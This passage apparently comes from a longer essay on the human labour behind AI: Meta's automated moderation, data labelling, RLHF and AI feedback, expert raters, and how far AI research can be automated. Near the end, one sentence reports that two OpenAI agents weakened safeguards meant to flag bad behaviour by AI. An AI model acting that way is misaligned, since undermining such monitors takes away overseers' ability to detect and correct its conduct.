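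Meta said in June that AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That headline overstates the plan. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a goal of replacing more than 90 percent of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of the year. A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year and that people still usually handled appeals.

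By November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian that the results were poor. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's report of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees said that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations.

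Both accounts could be right. Average accuracy can improve while results in Turkish or Amharic get worse, and Meta gave no breakdown by language. If the 13 percent refers to mistakes per decision, a system that made 15 percent more decisions would make about as many mistakes in total as the people it replaced. The employees had watched colleagues lose their jobs, and they described cases without giving rates. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that an outside monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose sixfold, but such a group counts the cases that reach it, and some of those accounts may have broken the rules.

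Meta's plans are weaker evidence than its results, because the company has misjudged AI before. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60 percent, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. That plan concerned staff in general. In moderation, half the review work had already moved to software by June, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that AI cannot do the job at all.

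### Whether platforms should automate

In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Tarleton Gillespie argues that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should". Companies treat AI as an inevitable result of their platforms' size, but they chose to grow. Gillespie suggests that if a platform has become too big for people to govern, its size might be what needs to change.

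Llansó (2020), in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, objects to using the technology to filter posts before they are published. Prior restraint means stopping speech before publication instead of judging it afterwards. A filter that checks every upload does this even if it never makes a mistake, because each post needs approval before it appears. The objection is strongest when a government requires the filter. It is weaker against software that reviews posts already online, and few people would extend it to known images of child abuse.

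*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a community works out what its rules mean through deliberation and appeals, while AI can only look backward. The claim about AI is too strong, since a language model can apply a rule that someone wrote this morning. But the model's verdict doesn't give members a say in whether the rule was good, and contract moderators like Max Breen had little say either.

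Defenders of automation can argue that human moderation is also bad. Human moderators disagree, get tired and miss most of the hate speech on a platform, and the work injures some of them. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who finds the critics' position awkward because they disapprove when moderators are traumatised but complain about lost jobs and accountability when software takes over. Heer replies, much as Gillespie does, that Meta built platforms too large to moderate well by either method.

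The reply is most persuasive for graphic video, which Meta has listed among the tasks for its new systems. A company could automate that review and keep people for appeals and ambiguous posts. This would not spare everyone, though. The community manager who called herself a "sin-eater" was worn down by hateful comments, the kind of content that is still hardest for software to judge.

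## Hidden human work in AI: the critical tradition and its opponents

Moderation is one kind of data work, the paid human work of producing, labelling, ranking or checking the data and outputs of AI systems. The same people often do several kinds. *Making Data* (2024), a study of Brazilian platform workers, describes Pedro, a 54-year-old broker who also transcribes audio, classifies ratings of advertisements and catalogues search terms for Google. He used to screen pornographic and violent posts. Roberts's essay is part of a body of research that treats AI as something these workers make.

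### Moderation among other kinds of hidden work

The book closest to Roberts's argument is *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri. They studied people who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and found, as Roberts had, that customers often thought software had done the work. Gray and Suri also offer a reason why the need for such workers could be permanent even if AI has no fixed limit. In what they call the paradox of automation's last mile, once software can do a task, companies try to automate a harder one and hire people for the part that software can't do yet. Each job is temporary, but another follows it. This describes the last twenty years well, though it would stop being true if software could handle new tasks from the start.

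Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which came out a month after Roberts's chapter, has a much broader scope. Crawford treats AI as an extractive industry and follows it from a lithium mine in Nevada to an Amazon warehouse. Like Roberts and her editors, Crawford believes that nothing online is immaterial, but she writes less about the decisions individual workers had to make.

Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, extend the idea of hidden labour to people who don't know they are doing it. Anyone who solves a "not a robot" puzzle or gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up supplies training data without pay. Their most troubling example is Amazon's delivery drivers, who work for subcontractors under cameras that detect yawning and hard braking. The footage helps improve the surveillance software, and drivers must sign a consent form to get the job. Nemer and Sobral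 (2025) analyse such arrangements as heteromation, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term for shifting necessary work onto people at a system's margins. A YouTube user who flags a forbidden video is doing heteromated work.

Moderation adds an accountability problem that most of these cases lack. Someone who draws boxes around bicycles in a photograph makes no decision about another person, but a moderator decides whether a stranger's post stays up. Hiding the moderator also hides who made that decision. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a four-country study of data work, cites Roberts's 2019 book, so researchers in the wider field draw on her account of moderators.

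The collection had a friendly reception outside universities. VentureBeat recommended it to people who deploy AI and to those who make policy, though its review discussed other chapters but not Roberts's. One complaint was that the book offers few remedies. Williams and Miceli propose more concrete remedies than most of this literature. They want companies to tell users how their data is used, let them opt out and offer them compensation, and they want governments to enforce international labour standards on data work.

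### Training, checking and impersonating AI

*The Trainer, the Verifier, the Imitator* (2020), by Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville, sorts data work by function. Trainers prepare the examples a system learns from. Marketplace's *The human labor behind AI chatbots and other smart tools* (2023) describes a labelling centre in China where workers marked bicycles, pedestrians and pushchairs in street scenes for a self-driving car project. One of them earned about $11,000 a year plus commission, twice the average local salary, so data work isn't badly paid everywhere.

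Verifiers check what a system produces. Microsoft runs a platform for this, the Universal Human Relevance System, where people it calls judges do small tasks such as assessing relevance. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that 385 of the workers it surveyed had used the platform, more than had used any other.

Imitators do the work that customers believe a machine is doing. The best-known alleged case is Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Customers identify themselves at the entrance, cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022, when the company's target was 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon denied that anyone watched shoppers live to produce their receipts. It said the staff labelled video to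 improve the software, and confirmed purchases in a small minority of visits when the software could not reliably determine what a shopper had taken.

Amazon didn't deny employing the people, but said they were what Tubaro and colleagues would call trainers and verifiers, not imitators. The distinction matters because a system that needs help with one sale in twenty is mostly automatic, unlike one that needs it with seven in ten. The 700 figure was two years old when Amazon replied, so both accounts could be true if the software had improved. But Amazon gave no number, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

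Williams and Miceli cite a clearer case, in which researchers found workers in Madagascar watching the feeds of supposedly AI-powered security cameras day and night. They are less convincing when they infer how often people stand in for AI from an investment firm's finding that 40 percent of 2,830 European "AI start-ups" showed no evidence of using AI. Many of those firms may have been running ordinary software rather than relying on people.

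Tubaro and colleagues also claimed that this work was a structural part of AI production and would not disappear once the technology matured. That was a reasonable forecast in 2020, since better systems had so far needed more labelled data.

### Roberts on the labelling behind chatbots

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, twenty months after Roberts's chapter, and she applied her argument to it in the Marketplace interview the following March. Companies train chatbots on huge amounts of internet text, much of it vile, and somebody has to identify what the product should not repeat. Time magazine had just reported that workers in Kenya were doing this for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. They labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that software could learn to detect similar text. Contractors in the United States received $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, according to Williams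 and Miceli.

Roberts called such labelling "content moderation before the fact". The comparison is a good one because the outsourcing, the material and the injuries are similar. The labels have a wider effect than a moderator's decisions, though, because one set can train a filter that runs on millions of conversations. Roberts thought AI was exponentially increasing the number of people who did this kind of work, rather than eliminating it, but she gave no figures.

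Labellers also did more than remove filth. In the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for this in its 2022 InstructGPT research, and people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* quotes AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, who called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the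 quality of current models. She and others argued that companies deliberately played it down.

InstructGPT supports both sides of the dispute. It shows that human judgment made an enormous difference and that a few dozen people could supply enough of it.

### Getting more from each human label

Since then, engineers have found several ways to rely less on human judgment. One is AI feedback, which means training a model on another model's judgments instead of people's. Anthropic published an influential version, called constitutional AI, in December 2022. Researchers write a short list of principles. The model answers a provocative request, generates a criticism of its answer based on one of the principles, and then revises the answer. Engineers train the model on these revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training the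 reward model.

People still wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the 183,000 provocative requests. They also made the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful, since Anthropic used AI feedback only for harmlessness. Google researchers later tested replacing human feedback with AI feedback when training a model to write summaries. The test still relied on human raters, who preferred summaries from a model trained with AI feedback to those from an earlier version 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for a model trained with human feedback. The AI labels were nearly as good and far cheaper.

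Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. In the Self-Instruct experiment of 2022, people wrote 175 sample tasks. A program prompted GPT-3 with a few of them at a time to generate new ones, discarded near-duplicates and added the rest to the pool, until it held about 52,000 instructions, or 300 for every one written by a person. An expert who checked 200 of them found faults in nearly half the accompanying examples, but training on them still improved the model considerably. GPT-3 could generate the tasks only because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody had paid the writers for that use.

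In mathematics and programming, software can do the marking. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far this could go with R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025. The model generates a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training method then compares each reward r with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

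If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. For code, the program can run tests instead of comparing results. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 percent, although nobody gave it worked solutions during this stage of training.

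DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against Roberts's 2023 claim that AI at best imitates human thinking and "is only as good as the material that goes into it". The model began with human text, but it improved by trying things and finding out which worked. People still wrote the problems and supplied the correct results, and DeepSeek's more polished model, R1, also learned from examples that human annotators had tidied up.

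AI work also still needs checking. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It revised fourteen others. A proof-checking program can rule out such errors in a formal proof, but a manuscript in ordinary prose needs a careful reader, human or otherwise.

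Moderation benefits less from this method than mathematics does, because a program can't mark a decision as correct until somebody has settled the rule.

### More money for fewer beginners

All three techniques reduce the number of human labels needed for a given gain in ability, but companies may still buy more labels in total. A company that needs a tenth as many labels for each gain but pursues twenty times as much improvement buys twice as many as before. Both sides can therefore be right, since the critics are mostly talking about the total number of labels and their opponents about the number needed for each gain.

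Spending has grown. Marketplace cites a Grand View Research estimate of $2.2 billion for the whole data collection and labelling market in 2022. Surge AI, a single American supplier, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Definitions of the market vary, and revenue isn't the same as wages, but the trend is evidence against the idea that AI feedback had already made human labels unnecessary.

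The kind of worker companies paid changed more. In 2023 labelling often meant applying tedious rules to simple pictures. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) describes 43 pages of instructions for labelling clothes, which told workers to include leggings but not tights. It also reports pay in Kenya of as little as a dollar an hour. Many contractors on Mechanical Turk had begun to use AI for such tasks. Companies that paid for human judgment therefore sometimes got a chatbot's, the reverse of what Roberts's title describes.

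A person who can't solve a problem is also a poor judge of the answer, so better models need better-qualified raters. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza told NPR Illinois that some Americans were already earning $30 an hour or more for rating chatbot answers. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, while planning to expand its team of specialists tenfold. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI, said the next month that it had more than 30,000 contractors, paid them over $85 an hour on average and spent more than $1.5 million a day on them.

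Those figures work out to about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 2,200 people working eight-hour shifts. Divided among 30,000 contractors, that is about 35 minutes each. Expert data work may pay well by the hour, but it can't have been a steady job for most of these people.

Experts' work can also be reused more widely. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers. A language model then applied the criteria, and it can do so for every new chatbot without consulting the physicians again. PhotoDNA likewise based many automated judgments on one human judgment.

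The older kind of work hasn't gone away. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Ghostcrafting AI*, spent eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh, who rented computers in internet cafés, followed tutorials in languages they barely knew and disguised their identities to get work. Nobody knows how many such workers there are, and the World Bank's 2023 estimate for online gig workers of every kind ran from 154 million to 435 million. That range is too wide to show whether many of them have lost their jobs to AI feedback. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that demand for human judgment has grown and the best-paid work has moved away from the people Roberts was worried about.

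### AI research as a test of "always"

AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. This is a demanding test of the strong version of the claim that AI will always need human work, which says that people will always have to decide individual cases. If software could design, train and check its successors, the remaining human work might no longer be needed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much of this work the company's coding agents can do. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without anyone stepping in, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI points out that part of the increase may reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

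Success also varied greatly by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Research involves long chains of such tasks, so the chance of failure compounds. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, the agents would complete all five unaided about 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent per task, they would do so 77 percent of the time. Modest-looking improvements in each step could therefore suddenly remove most of the need for help.

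Google's figures point to more human involvement. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It also reported that the company had seen no significant acceleration in its overall progress. The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, since OpenAI counted tasks that researchers chose to hand over and Google counted changes to code. "Steering" could also mean anything from a sentence of instruction to an afternoon of corrections. A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was describing assistance to scientists,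 which is consistent with people being involved in most code changes.

Having good ideas seems harder to automate than carrying them out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage would last.

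These results support the claim that AI still relied on human work in late 2026, even at the companies with the best AI and the strongest reasons to do without people, but not that it always will, because the share of work that agents finish alone roughly doubled in seven months. Some of the remaining human work exists because the agents have become more capable. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, and that the company's recorded effort on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September.

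The people doing this work are in a very different position from the moderators whom Roberts struggled to find. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about working with its agents and published the results. The median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents.
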